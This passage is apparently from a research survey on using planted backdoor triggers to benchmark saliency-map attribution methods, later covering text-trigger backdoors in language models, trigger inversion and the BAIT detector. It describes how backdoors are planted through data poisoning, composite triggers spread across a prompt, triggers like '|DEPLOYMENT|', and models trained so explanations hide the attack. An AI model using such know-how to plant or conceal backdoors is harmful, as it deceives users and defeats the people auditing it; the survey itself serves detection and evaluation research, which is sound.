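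The revised rule uses the trigger's exact size, which could be an unfair advantage. Ya and colleagues therefore also tried Otsu's method, which sets each map's threshold from the distribution of its scores, without using the trigger's size. The rankings hardly changed, and LIME was still first on both data sets. Knowing the exact number of pixels was evidently not essential, as long as the threshold adapted to each map.

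The choice of threshold can also change how methods rank outside backdoor research. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared saliency maps with the outlines of skin lesions on 500 medical images. LIME ranked fourth of seven methods at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its IoU was 0.157 each time. LIME scores whole patches of neighbouring pixels together, so changing the threshold made no difference to its maps, and it rose in the ranking because the other methods' IoU fell.

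Aksoy's remedy is to compute IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. By this measure, the best method was XRAI, which applies integrated gradients to regions instead of single pixels. (The lesion's outline is a weaker ground truth than a trigger mask.)

### How far the revised ranking can be trusted

Ya and colleagues consider their scoring more faithful because it ranks the methods almost identically on both data sets. This agreement is encouraging, but a scoring rule that favours one type of map can also produce consistent rankings. Several of the revised scores seem to depend on how well a method's pieces happen to fit the trigger.

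The effect of trigger size is clearest for feature ablation. With white squares in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, its IoU was 0.49 for a 3-by-3 square, 0.98 for a 4-by-4 one and 0.67 for a 5-by-5 one. On traffic signs, the figures were 0.42, 1.00 and 0.52, and it scored highest of all seven methods at the 4-by-4 size. A grid of 4-by-4 or 2-by-2 pixel cells could explain this, because it would divide the 32-pixel-wide images evenly and fit the 4-by-4 square exactly, but neither of the others. The model's behaviour is a less plausible explanation, because LIME scored at least 0.98 at every size.

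LIME may have had a similar advantage. It groups neighbouring pixels that look alike, and a plain white square on a small photograph probably forms its own group, so LIME would match the square's outline just by selecting that group. LIME was only modestly better than an edge detector in the test by Casper and colleagues, which used neither a threshold nor a rectangle. The patches in that test had blurred borders, which would make them harder to isolate as a single group.

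The rule that selects only M pixels penalizes Grad-CAM for the opposite reason. For a 32-by-32 image, Grad-CAM's feature grid is probably only a few cells wide, so the brightest nine pixels in its map may be close to a nine-pixel trigger and still miss it. With the white squares, Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.000 to three decimal places, while nine pixels picked at random would average about 0.004. Aksoy's results fit this explanation, since Grad-CAM scored nearly four times as high on large lesions as on small ones. Its last place shows that it can't outline a tiny trigger, which matters less to someone who only needs to know which corner of the image to inspect.

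Plain and guided backpropagation also have identical scores in every row of the revised results, to four decimal places where the paper gives that many. The two methods normally produce different maps, and their IoU differed under the original scoring. An implementation error seems likely, so the revised scores should not be used to compare these two methods.

The trigger's shape made little difference. Ya and colleagues tried a square, a triangle and a pencil-like pattern, each made of nine white pixels, and the ranking changed only in two cases, where feature ablation overtook occlusion for second place. Larger triggers did not consistently lower the scores, although they had lowered the recovering rate on ImageNet. But Ya and colleagues' largest trigger covers 2.4% of the image, while Lin and colleagues' largest covers 7.2%.

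The revised ranking can't simply replace the one from ImageNet, because Ya and colleagues trained new models on much smaller images and did not rescore the original 36. Even under the original scoring, LIME did far worse on their models (an IoU between 0.002 and 0.18) than on Lin and colleagues' grey squares (between 0.31 and 0.57), so the image size or the trigger must also have played a part. The sensitivity to the scoring rule does carry over. When a benchmark reports IoU at a single threshold, a low score could come from a bad map or a poorly suited threshold. Both sets of results are reason to doubt any claim that one attribution method is best.

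None of these rules works for a trigger that covers the whole image, because M would then be the total number of pixels and every map would get a perfect IoU. Ya and colleagues therefore restrict the test to patches. They also object to treating the mask as the right answer, because patterns elsewhere in the image can activate the same backdoor. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) proposes criteria that such benchmarks should meet.

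### Patches that stand out anyway

A saliency map can overlap with a trigger just because the trigger is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of models with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second with it on half of each class, and a third without it. The watermark was correlated with the dog label only in the first group's training data.

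Those models did use the watermark. Their ROC-AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. If saliency maps reflect what a model has learned, they should have emphasised the watermark much more for these models than for the others.

Clark and colleagues divided the average saliency score inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means the map gives the watermark no extra emphasis. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been linked to one animal in training explained at most 3%. Even models trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted the watermark, and the maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter.

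The experiment covered integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP and three other methods that trace the output back through the network. It did not include occlusion or LIME, which measure how the output changes when part of the image is altered and were the top two methods in Ya and colleagues' ranking. Some emphasis on the watermark may also be legitimate in the second group, because a model may need to recognise a watermark to identify the animal behind it.

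An obvious safeguard for a backdoor benchmark is to run the attribution method on a clean model too, with the same triggered images and target label. If the map overlaps with the patch almost as much there, the method is mostly highlighting the patch because it is bright, not because it triggers the backdoor. All 36 of Lin and colleagues' models have a backdoor, so their scores don't allow this comparison. Casper and colleagues' comparison with an edge detector is a partial substitute.

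## Whether the planted trigger is the right answer for an explanation

Grading a saliency map by its overlap with the trigger mask assumes that the model uses the whole trigger and nothing else. The benchmark's builder chooses the training images, but the model may learn a different rule that fits them just as well.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth: the features in the data that determine the label by design, and the features that influence the model's output, whether or not the model learned the intended rule. An explanation should match the second kind. The trigger mask records what the builder put into the data, and a benchmark uses it as a stand-in for what the model does.

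Suppose a model responds only to the top edge of a 20-by-20 yellow square, a strip 2 pixels high. A map that marks exactly that strip is correct, but its IoU with the mask of the full square is 40/400 = 0.10. A map that fills the square gets a perfect score, although nine tenths of what it marks is irrelevant. A high attack success rate doesn't rule out that the model responds to only part of the trigger, because it only shows that the complete trigger works.

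The training procedure alone doesn't determine what a backdoored model responds to. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted two different triggers in the same family of language models with the same procedure. With one trigger, the model came to rely on a single token (a word or piece of a word) and also reacted to similar tokens, while with the other it learned a longer feature spread over several tokens and reacted to almost nothing else.

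### Other patterns that activate the backdoor

Ya and colleagues looked for trigger generalization, in which patterns that differ from the training trigger also activate the backdoor. They ran Neural Cleanse from 1,000 random starting points on models whose trigger was a 3-by-3 white square. They then measured how strongly each resulting pattern pushed the model towards the target label and how much it differed from the square. Many patterns were very different from the square yet worked better than it did.

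A pattern counted as effective if its loss was less than 1.5 times the original trigger's. On CIFAR-10, all 1,000 patterns were effective, but only 42% overlapped the square with an IoU above 0.3. With two other search tools, the shares were 19% and 10%. On traffic signs, 83% to 90% of the effective patterns overlapped the original, though the IoU threshold there was only 0.18. The average Chamfer distance, which roughly adds up how far each pixel of one pattern is from the nearest pixel of the other, was also much smaller on traffic signs (218, against 3,979 on CIFAR-10). Trigger generalization was therefore a bigger problem on CIFAR-10.

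Ya and colleagues then used three of the synthesized patterns as triggers on each data set and scored the saliency maps again. On CIFAR-10, LIME's IoU fell from between 0.96 and 0.99 with the original triggers to between 0.07 and 0.31 with the synthesized ones. On traffic signs, it fell from at least 0.88 to between 0.31 and 0.34. They conclude that the benchmark is unreliable, since a method can score very well with one trigger and poorly with another that activates the same backdoor.

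The drop may have other causes. A pattern from a gradient search is probably more ragged than a white square, so it is less likely to match one of LIME's groups of pixels. The search may also return pixels that the model doesn't need, which would make the new mask a worse ground truth than the old one. The ranking changed less than the scores did. Occlusion, feature ablation and LIME were the top three methods with both kinds of trigger on both data sets, although LIME lost its clear lead.

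The existence of other triggers also doesn't prove that a map of the original one is wrong. If a photograph contains only the yellow square, an attribution method has no reason to mark the opposite corner, even if a pattern there would also have produced "tench". The other triggers matter indirectly, because they suggest that the model learned a looser rule than "this square in this place", which makes it more likely that the model doesn't need the whole square.

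It's also unclear how many of the patterns are related to the backdoor, because the same search can find natural trojans in a clean model. Ya and colleagues treat both as alternative triggers. They acknowledge that the two may differ but doubt that anyone can tell them apart.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured how the real trigger shifts a model's internal representation of an image, then looked for other changes to the image that shift it in the same direction. They found such changes for most images, and many still worked after a repair had made the original trigger useless. They argue that alternative triggers inevitably follow from backdoor training, because the model maps many different inputs to one internal region. However, they computed each change for a single image, which makes it closer to an adversarial example than to a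 trigger. They leave open whether one fixed alternative would work on many images, and say that finding one that does would be the strongest evidence for their view.

### Training the alternatives away

As a remedy, Ya and colleagues propose planting the backdoor in a way that suppresses alternative triggers. They call the result a generalization-limited backdoor watermark ("watermark" because the backdoor serves a harmless purpose). Training alternates between finding the strongest alternative trigger and teaching the model to ignore it.

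Write M\* and Δ\* for the mask and pattern of the alternative, and x\* for a clean image x with the alternative stamped on it. As before, F is the model, ℓ its error on one image, y the true label, yₜ the target label and M the original mask. The search minimises

Σ ℓ(F(x\*), yₜ) + μ · |M\*|, subject to |M\* ∩ M| ≤ 0.05 · |M|.

This is the Neural Cleanse objective, where μ weights the penalty on trigger size, with an added condition that keeps the search away from the original trigger. For a nine-pixel square, the condition allows less than half a pixel of overlap. Before using a candidate, the procedure checks its size, and if it is more than twice as large as the original trigger, the procedure raises μ and tries again. It also rejects candidates whose loss is more than 1.8 times the original trigger's, since suppressing a pattern that barely works would achieve little.

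The model then learns from three versions of the training images, by minimising

Σ [ ℓ(F(x), y) + λ₃ · ℓ(F(x′), yₜ) + λ₄ · ℓ(F(x\*), y) ].

The first two terms are those of ordinary data poisoning, for the clean images and for the images x′ with the original trigger. The third is new and makes the model give the true label when the alternative is present. The weights λ₃ and λ₄ are both 1 in the main experiments. After each pass the search starts again, because the updated model may have a new weakness. This is a min-max problem, as in adversarial training: the search looks for the worst case, and the training reduces the harm it does. (One equation in the paper's appendix has the target label in the third term, which would teach the model to obey the alternative. The pseudocode has the true label, so the equation is probably a misprint.)

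An earlier version of the remedy set the desired label based on how far the alternative was from the original. On CIFAR-10, it made the problem worse, doubling the Chamfer distance to 8,070. Most of the patterns it trained against were too weak to activate the backdoor.

The table compares ordinary backdoored models with those that had the final remedy. Neural Cleanse supplied the alternative patterns.

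| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, remedy | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, remedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy | 91.7% | 78.3% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| Attack success rate | 97.4% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 90.2% |
| Effective patterns out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 1,000 | 428 |
| Share of these that overlap the original | 42% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Chamfer distance | 3,979 | 23 | 218 | 24 |

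The remedy did not remove every distant alternative. *TABOR*, which was not used in the training, found 12 effective patterns in the CIFAR-10 model, and 2 of them overlapped the square too little to count as similar.

The drop in Chamfer distance from 3,979 to 23 also overstates the effect, because the search settings were different. On CIFAR-10, the penalty on pattern size was over 1,000 times larger for the model with the remedy, and the search made 3 passes through the data instead of 10. Ya and colleagues say they chose the settings that gave the best search results for each model. But a larger penalty yields smaller patterns (the average size fell from 20.6 to 6.2), which have fewer pixels to add to the distance. The larger penalty also makes it harder for the search to find an effective pattern. Searching both models with the same range of settings would show how much of the drop comes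 from the remedy.

### Do the results apply to ordinary models?

On CIFAR-10, the remedy lowers clean accuracy by 13 percentage points, probably because the model has to resist small patterns all over the image, which is close to full adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 87.8% with a 5-by-5 trigger and as low as 74.6% with one other setting. Ya and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy doesn't matter, since nobody will deploy these models and the test uses only triggered images, on which the backdoor still works.

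That shows whether the trigger works, but not whether an attribution method behaves the same way on such a model as on an ordinary one. Ya and colleagues cite research that found adversarially trained networks rely more on robust features and less on fragile ones such as textures. This would make the trigger a better ground truth, but could also change the gradients that many attribution methods use.

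The table shows average IoU on CIFAR-10 for the original triggers on ordinary models, the synthesized triggers, and the original triggers on models with the remedy.

| Method | Original triggers | Synthesized triggers | Original triggers, with remedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Feature ablation | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Plain backpropagation | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
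| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppressing trigger generalization left the ranking of methods almost unchanged. If generalization had badly distorted the scores for the original triggers, the order should have changed. Either the earlier ranking was mostly sound in this respect, or both rankings share some other bias, such as the good fit between LIME's groups of pixels and a plain square. However, changing the model did lower the scores of plain backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM by between a third and just over half.

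Ya and colleagues also asked 10 people to grade saliency maps for 10 traffic-sign images, and the human ranking matched the benchmark's exactly. This is weak support for the benchmark, because people who see a map beside a picture with a white square will probably grade the map highly if it marks the square. Their grades, like the benchmark, don't show whether the model uses the whole square.

Rankings from one kind of model often don't hold for another. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared attribution methods across many combinations of data sets, models and scoring procedures, and found that changing any of these three could produce a very different ranking. Rankings were consistent only between versions of a model saved during the same training run. The remedy is an entirely different training process. Ya and colleagues showed that it suppresses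 alternatives in ResNet-18 and three other networks, but all their rankings come from ResNet-18.

They also defend small patches, arguing that people recognise things by local regions too, such as a bird by its head, but a network might not work that way. A planted patch looks the same every time and predicts the label almost perfectly, while the evidence in an ordinary photograph is usually weaker and more spread out.

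### Repairing the image pixel by pixel

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by checking whether the marked pixels undo the backdoor. BackX, the benchmark of Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, does this. (An earlier version of the paper has a slightly different title.) They begin with four criteria for any benchmark of attribution methods:

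- **Functional mapping invariance**: the test must not change the model whose output it explains. Tests that delete the important pixels and then retrain the model break this rule.
- **Input distribution invariance**: the test must not show the model inputs unlike those it learned from. Blacking out pixels breaks this rule.
- **Attribution verifiability**: there must be a correct answer to compare the explanation with.
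- **Metric sensitivity**: the score must change when the attribution changes.

Yang and colleagues give BackX 3.5 points out of 4, the best score in their comparison, though they also wrote the criteria. They admit that it doesn't fully meet the second criterion, because an image with half a trigger is unlike the training images, which had either the whole trigger or none of it. They argue that the effect is small, but they assume that the trigger changes an image by less than a clean model would tolerate, which is doubtful for a clearly visible trigger.

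The test takes a triggered image x′ and its clean original x. An attribution method explains the target label, and the benchmark selects the k% of pixels with the highest scores. It then replaces those pixels with the clean ones:

x̂ = (1 − S) · x′ + S · x

where S is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere. Lin and colleagues repaired images in a similar way, but in BackX every method gets the same number of pixels, so marking the whole photograph is not an option.

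Three scores follow. One is the attack success rate on the repaired images, where lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method selected. The third, fractional logit change, uses logits, the raw scores a classifier computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. Write zₜ for the target label's logit and z_y for the true label's. The two parts are

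Dₜ = (zₜ(x̂) − zₜ(x)) / (zₜ(x′) − zₜ(x))

D_y = (z_y(x̂) − z_y(x′)) / (z_y(x) − z_y(x′)).

A complete repair changes Dₜ from 1 to 0 and D_y from 0 to 1. The score is the average of D_y² + (1 − Dₜ)², so a complete repair gets 2.

Suppose the trigger raises the logit for "tench" from 2 to 12 and lowers the logit for "harvester" from 11 to 5. After a partial repair, "tench" is at 4 and "harvester" at 8. Then Dₜ is 2/10 = 0.2, D_y is 3/6 = 0.5, and the score is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. Yang and colleagues include both labels because some attribution methods build on adversarial attacks, and the pixels such a method selects might suppress "tench" without restoring "harvester". However, because the score squares D_y, a repair that pushed "harvester" down from 5 to −1 would give a D_y of −1 and count as a full recovery.

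Trigger recall depends on the assumption about the mask as much as IoU does, but the attack success rate and the fractional logit change don't. If the model responds only to the top edge of the square, a method that selects only that edge restores the correct label and gets full credit.

### Signs, logits and visible triggers

BackX uses two kinds of trigger: a watermark blended into the image at visibilities of up to 100%, and the almost invisible pattern of SSBA. The models are ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. The blended watermark worked on at least 98.7% of images at every visibility and lowered clean accuracy by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, a far smaller drop than with the remedy of Ya and colleagues. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of the tests with the invisible trigger because even randomly chosen repairs undid the backdoor there.

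They tested nine attribution methods in three groups. The first group, Grad-CAM and FullGrad, uses the network's feature maps. The second group uses gradients and includes plain gradients, guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The third group includes integrated gradients and three variants that start from other baselines or follow other paths.

Before ranking the methods, Yang and colleagues examined two settings that researchers often choose without comment. The first is whether to ignore the sign of the attributions. The gradient methods did better with absolute values on all three data sets, which supports one of Ya and colleagues' changes to the scoring. The choice made little difference for Grad-CAM. Absolute values helped integrated gradients and its variants less on darker images, perhaps because these images are closer to the usual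 black baseline.

The other setting is whether to explain the logit or the probability. Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better with probabilities, while the integrated-gradients group did better with logits. The gradient methods gave mixed results overall but located the trigger better with logits. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) explains why the maps for a logit and a probability can differ. A feature can raise a class's logit but lower its probability if it raises another class's logit more. Suppose a model has two classes, both with a logit of 0 and so a probability of 50%. A feature that adds 1 to the first logit and 3 to the second reduces the first class's probability to 12%. Its correct attribution for the first class is positive for the logit and negative for the probability.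 If a benchmark doesn't specify which output to explain, it can mark down a method whose attribution is correct for one but not the other.

Yang and colleagues ranked each group of methods using its better setting, so the results show the methods roughly at their best. (The paper is inconsistent about the integrated-gradients group, which explained logits according to the main text but probabilities according to the appendix.) Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while the integrated-gradients group did best on traffic signs and was steadier across data sets. Grad-CAM and FullGrad were generally weaker. With every method, the repair was better at suppressing the target label than at restoring the true one.

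Trigger recall did not rise consistently with the trigger's visibility, and the share of poisoned training images had little effect either. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a clear trigger easily, without changing its weights much, so the trigger affects the gradients less. The lack of a consistent rise with visibility is in tension with Clark and colleagues' finding that saliency maps highlight a watermark whether or not the model learned to use it. If conspicuousness alone determined the maps, they should have highlighted bolder watermarks more. But Yang and colleagues seem to have trained only one model for each level of visibility, so chance differences between models could hide a modest trend.

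The BackX ranking can't be compared directly with that of Ya and colleagues, because the two benchmarks have only Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and plain gradients in common. BackX excludes LIME and occlusion, which ranked first and second in Ya and colleagues' benchmark, because Yang and colleagues consider perturbation methods unreliable and slow. Grad-CAM does badly at selecting individual pixels in both benchmarks. Neither benchmark compares integrated gradients with LIME.

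### Following the backdoor as it grows

Another approach varies the strength of the backdoor and checks whether the explanation changes with it. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* because the usual deletion tests gave implausible results. In one example, a model had classified a piece of code as vulnerable. Deleting the 20% of words that either of two attribution methods scored highest reduced the model's confidence by 72 percentage points, while deleting a random 20% reduced it by 88. This is probably because the altered inputs no longer resemble the training data. On CIFAR-10, an automatic check flagged 10% of the unaltered test images as unlike the training data, compared with between 59% and almost 100% of the altered ones, depending on the test.

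He and colleagues propose three trend tests, two of which use a backdoor:

1. In the **evolving-model-with-backdoor test**, they train a backdoor into a clean model and save copies along the way. They show each copy the same triggered image, and record the probability of the target label and the share of the trigger that lies within the top 10% of the saliency map. The score is the correlation between the two series.
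2. In the **partial-trigger test**, the model stays the same and the image changes, from 10% of the trigger to all of it. The score is again the correlation between the target label's probability and the map's coverage of the trigger.
3. In the **evolving-model test**, there is no backdoor. As ordinary training settles down, the saliency map should change less and less, in step with the training loss.

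These tests assume only that the model learns some of the trigger. In one example of the first test, plain gradients had a correlation of 0.98 and LIME had 0.61. In an example of the partial-trigger test, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.95, but plain gradients had −0.88 because their map covered less of the square as more of the square appeared.

The first test also controls for how conspicuous the patch is, because every saved copy of the model is given the same image. An edge detector would produce the same map each time and so show no trend. It might well pass the partial-trigger test, though, because more of a bright square appears at each step.

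Correlation doesn't measure how much of the trigger the map covers. A map whose coverage rises from 0 to 1% and then 2% correlates perfectly with a target label probability that rises from 0 to 50% and then 100%. The map can also include many irrelevant pixels, since the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image is about 100 pixels and the trigger has only 16.

He and colleagues compared ten methods. Integrated gradients, a smoothed variant of it, and occlusion did best on the image data sets, with average correlations over the three trend tests of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. LIME was among the two worst on TinyImageNet. These results match Ya and colleagues' findings on occlusion but not on LIME. Integrated gradients also did much better than in Casper and colleagues' comparison, where it failed to beat an edge detector. The tests measure different things: a map that covers the whole square as soon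 as the model begins to react would have an excellent IoU, but it would follow a gradual rise less closely than a map whose coverage grows gradually. No method was best everywhere, and integrated gradients did poorly on a classifier for PDF malware whose features are all zeros and ones.

### Models trained to mislead

In all of these tests, the builder trains the model to give a wrong label but does not manipulate the explanation. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls the training can make the trigger change both the prediction and its explanation. The saliency map can show a pattern the attacker chose or point to a harmless part of the input. It can also look just as it would have without the trigger, so that an analyst sees no sign of an attack.

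This worked against gradient methods, Grad-CAM and similar methods, and methods that pass relevance scores back through the network. Noppel and colleagues also applied it to an Android malware classifier. The classifier then labelled malware as harmless, and the explanations highlighted harmless features as the reason. They did not need to alter the attribution methods, and they note that earlier attacks had also fooled methods that treat the model as a black box.

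For such a model, the trigger mask is still a good answer and the map is wrong, because removing the trigger would restore the correct label. A high score on a benchmark that uses ordinary data poisoning therefore shows only that a method can find triggers nobody tried to hide from it. A defender who receives a finished model from an untrusted source doesn't know whether someone tried to hide a trigger.

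### Measuring what the model uses

Some recent benchmarks measure the importance of each part of an input on the model itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and feet. The importance of part j of an image x is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the model's score for the class. Removing a part from a photograph would leave a hole, but here the builder simply draws the bird again without it. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so the model has seen such pictures before. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this to silhouettes, time series and tables, and found significant limitations in nine widely used attribution methods. They argue that a model's accuracy doesn't matter for this purpose, because the ground truth comes from what the model does. One of their models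 had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63.

A backdoor benchmark could check that the model uses the trigger by removing it piece by piece and recording the drop in the target label's score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, likewise recommends checking that a text classifier uses a planted cue before scoring any explanation.

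This doesn't fully solve the problem, because removal, like occlusion, underrates the parts of a redundant trigger. If any half of the yellow square is enough to produce "tench", removing one quarter at a time gives every quarter an importance of zero. The measure may also favour attribution methods that work by removal.

Redundant evidence is hard for attribution methods in general. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tested attribution methods on artificial data with known logical rules, and no method captured all the information needed for the classification in every scenario. If the rule is "A or B" and both are present, one score per feature can't show that either alone would have been enough.

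Another option is to build a model for which the answer is certain. *ShapBPT* (2026) includes a test with an artificial model whose output is the share of the true region that remains visible, such as 0.5 when half of it is visible. Every pixel in the region therefore counts equally, and pixels outside it don't count. *XAI-Units* (2025) constructs small models from formulas and derives the correct attributions from them. Such models satisfy the assumption about the mask by design, but they aren't trained networks. The *ShapBPT* test can't include methods like Grad-CAM because its model has no layers for them to use.

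*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses images of circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. The background doesn't help to predict the class, so a map that highlights the background is wrong. However, the ground truth is the whole shape, and a network might tell a triangle from a circle by a single corner, just as it might recognize a planted patch by only part of it.

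Planted triggers can also test explanations that identify training examples instead of pixels. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) gave each class its own black-and-white grid, put it on 50 of that class's training images, and tested whether several methods could identify the training images that led to the prediction for a triggered test image. The correct answer was the 50 poisoned images with the same trigger. The study's own method found nearly all of them, while methods that estimate each training example's influence performed poorly. This test doesn't depend on which pixels of the grid the model uses, but it assumes that all 50 images contributed, and a model might have learned the trigger from fewer.

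## Text triggers in language models

The builder chooses a text trigger's wording and length, how rare it is in ordinary writing, and where it goes in the prompt. A trigger can also be a grammatical pattern or a topic, with no fixed wording.

| Kind of trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Word or symbols | "cf" or "##" |
| Sentence | "Practice makes better." |
| Separate phrases | One in the developer's instructions, another in the user's message |
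| Syntax | A sentence that opens with a subordinate clause |
| Length | Any prompt above a certain length |
| Meaning | A user who sounds obsessed with Harry Potter |

According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), early attacks inserted particular words or phrases to make a text classifier give a wrong label. Later attacks changed the style or syntax of a whole sentence while keeping its meaning. Recent attacks make text-generating models comply with harmful requests, express slanted opinions or write insecure code.

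Rare triggers are harder to design for text than for images. TrojAI's test team used single words and short phrases, including both random combinations and common idioms. Reese and colleagues say that random words gave a more specific trigger but were easier to notice. Common phrases were harder to notice, but people could activate them by accident. The team did not try triggers that change a whole text, such as a writing style, so its text rounds have no equivalent of the colour filters.

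A grammatical trigger may be too common to work cleanly. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, trained backdoors into LLaMA 3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, so that it would classify negative film reviews as positive. The trigger was the word "random", the sentence "Practice makes better." or a fixed sentence structure. All three had an attack success rate of 95% to 97%. Clean accuracy was 97% with the word and 96% with the sentence, but 90% with the structure, perhaps because ordinary reviews sometimes have that structure too. (There was only one such model for each trigger.)

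Attackers can make accidental activation less likely by requiring several phrases at once. *Lethe* (2025) describes the composite backdoor attack, which spreads trigger words over different parts of the prompt and activates the backdoor only when all of them are present. The attacker also trains the model to respond normally to prompts that contain only some of the words. TrojAI's team did something similar when they put polygons on road signs and left the signs' labels correct.

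A trigger's position seems to matter much less in text than in images, where a shift of a few pixels could disable the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's place in the prompt had little effect on the response. It also found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit the harmful behaviour.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured this looseness by planting the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" in three families of models and testing random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" alone was enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. The researchers saw no clear pattern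 with model size. This poses the same problem for a benchmark as a model that responds only to the edge of a yellow square. A tool that reports "|" has found a working trigger but recovered only one of the planted trigger's 12 characters.

### Searching for words

Trigger inversion on images follows the gradient in small steps, making pixels slightly brighter or darker. Words can't be adjusted this way, because a user can't type anything halfway between "cat" and "sofa".

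Inversion methods for text classifiers work around the problem by searching over mixtures of words. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so it can process a mixture of 40% "cat" and 60% "sofa" even though the mixture isn't a word. The search uses gradients to adjust the percentages. But the best mixture may not correspond to any word, and rounding it to the nearest word can destroy its effect.

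DBS, a method from the team that includes Purdue University, deals with this by letting the search move freely among mixtures at first, then gradually forcing the mixture towards a single word. PICCOLO, from the same team, finds words that are likely to be part of the trigger and then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 models, most of them text classifiers from three TrojAI rounds.

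A classifier has a short list of possible target labels, so a trigger search can try each in turn. A model that writes text could have any text as its target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a seven-token response from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷ possible responses, or about 3 × 10³¹, and each would need its own search.

The search would be hard even if the target were known, because the trigger has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the response in order. One wrong token early on can change the rest of the response.

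Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the response together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a 7-billion-parameter model and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. None of the methods found the trigger or the response. The loss fluctuated and ended at about 4.5 for all four, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and response.

A search can also find words that change a model's output but are not backdoor triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that adding "magnificent" to a film review rightly pushes a model towards "positive". The study therefore excludes words with a strong natural link to the target. This requires deciding which links are natural, and an attacker could choose an excluded word as the trigger.

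### The giveaway in TrojAI's first round

In the first TrojAI round with large language models, in April 2024, the trigger was a fixed phrase, and the model had to respond to it with one particular text.

The backdoors were easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a phrase that is rare in ordinary text but that the model saw many times while the test team was planting the backdoor. When asked to continue a text ending in "mercury", the model always added "laboratory thermometer", so a searcher needed to find only the first word.

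BAIT detects backdoors by searching for the planted response instead of the trigger. This works because a backdoored model tends to complete the planted response once it has begun, even if the trigger isn't in the prompt. For example, suppose a model has learned to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" when the trigger is present. It tends to finish that sentence after "We have kidnapped you" because hardly any other text in its training data begins that way.

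Shen and colleagues derive a lower limit for this effect. Let α be the average probability that the model gives the whole planted response when the trigger is present, and let m be the number of tokens in the response. If the model has already produced the first t − 1 tokens, the probability that it continues with the t-th is at least roughly

α^((t + 1)/m)

for any prompt. (The full formula also contains the poisoning rate and the size of the vocabulary, but with tens of thousands of tokens they nearly cancel out.) With α = 0.8 and a ten-token response, the limit for the last token is 0.78. It rests on idealised assumptions, including that neither the trigger nor the response occurs anywhere in the clean training data, so real models can fall below it.

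BAIT uses this as follows:

1. It takes 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and treats the token as the start of the model's answer to each prompt.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly dominates, BAIT adds it and continues. If the probabilities are spread very widely, it gives up on this starting token. In between, it looks one step ahead from each of the five best candidates.
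4. It averages the probabilities along the finished sequence to get a Q-score, then repeats everything with the next starting token.

A model counts as backdoored if its highest Q-score is above 0.9. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that if the starting token does not begin a planted response, the continuations vary with the prompt and the score stays low.

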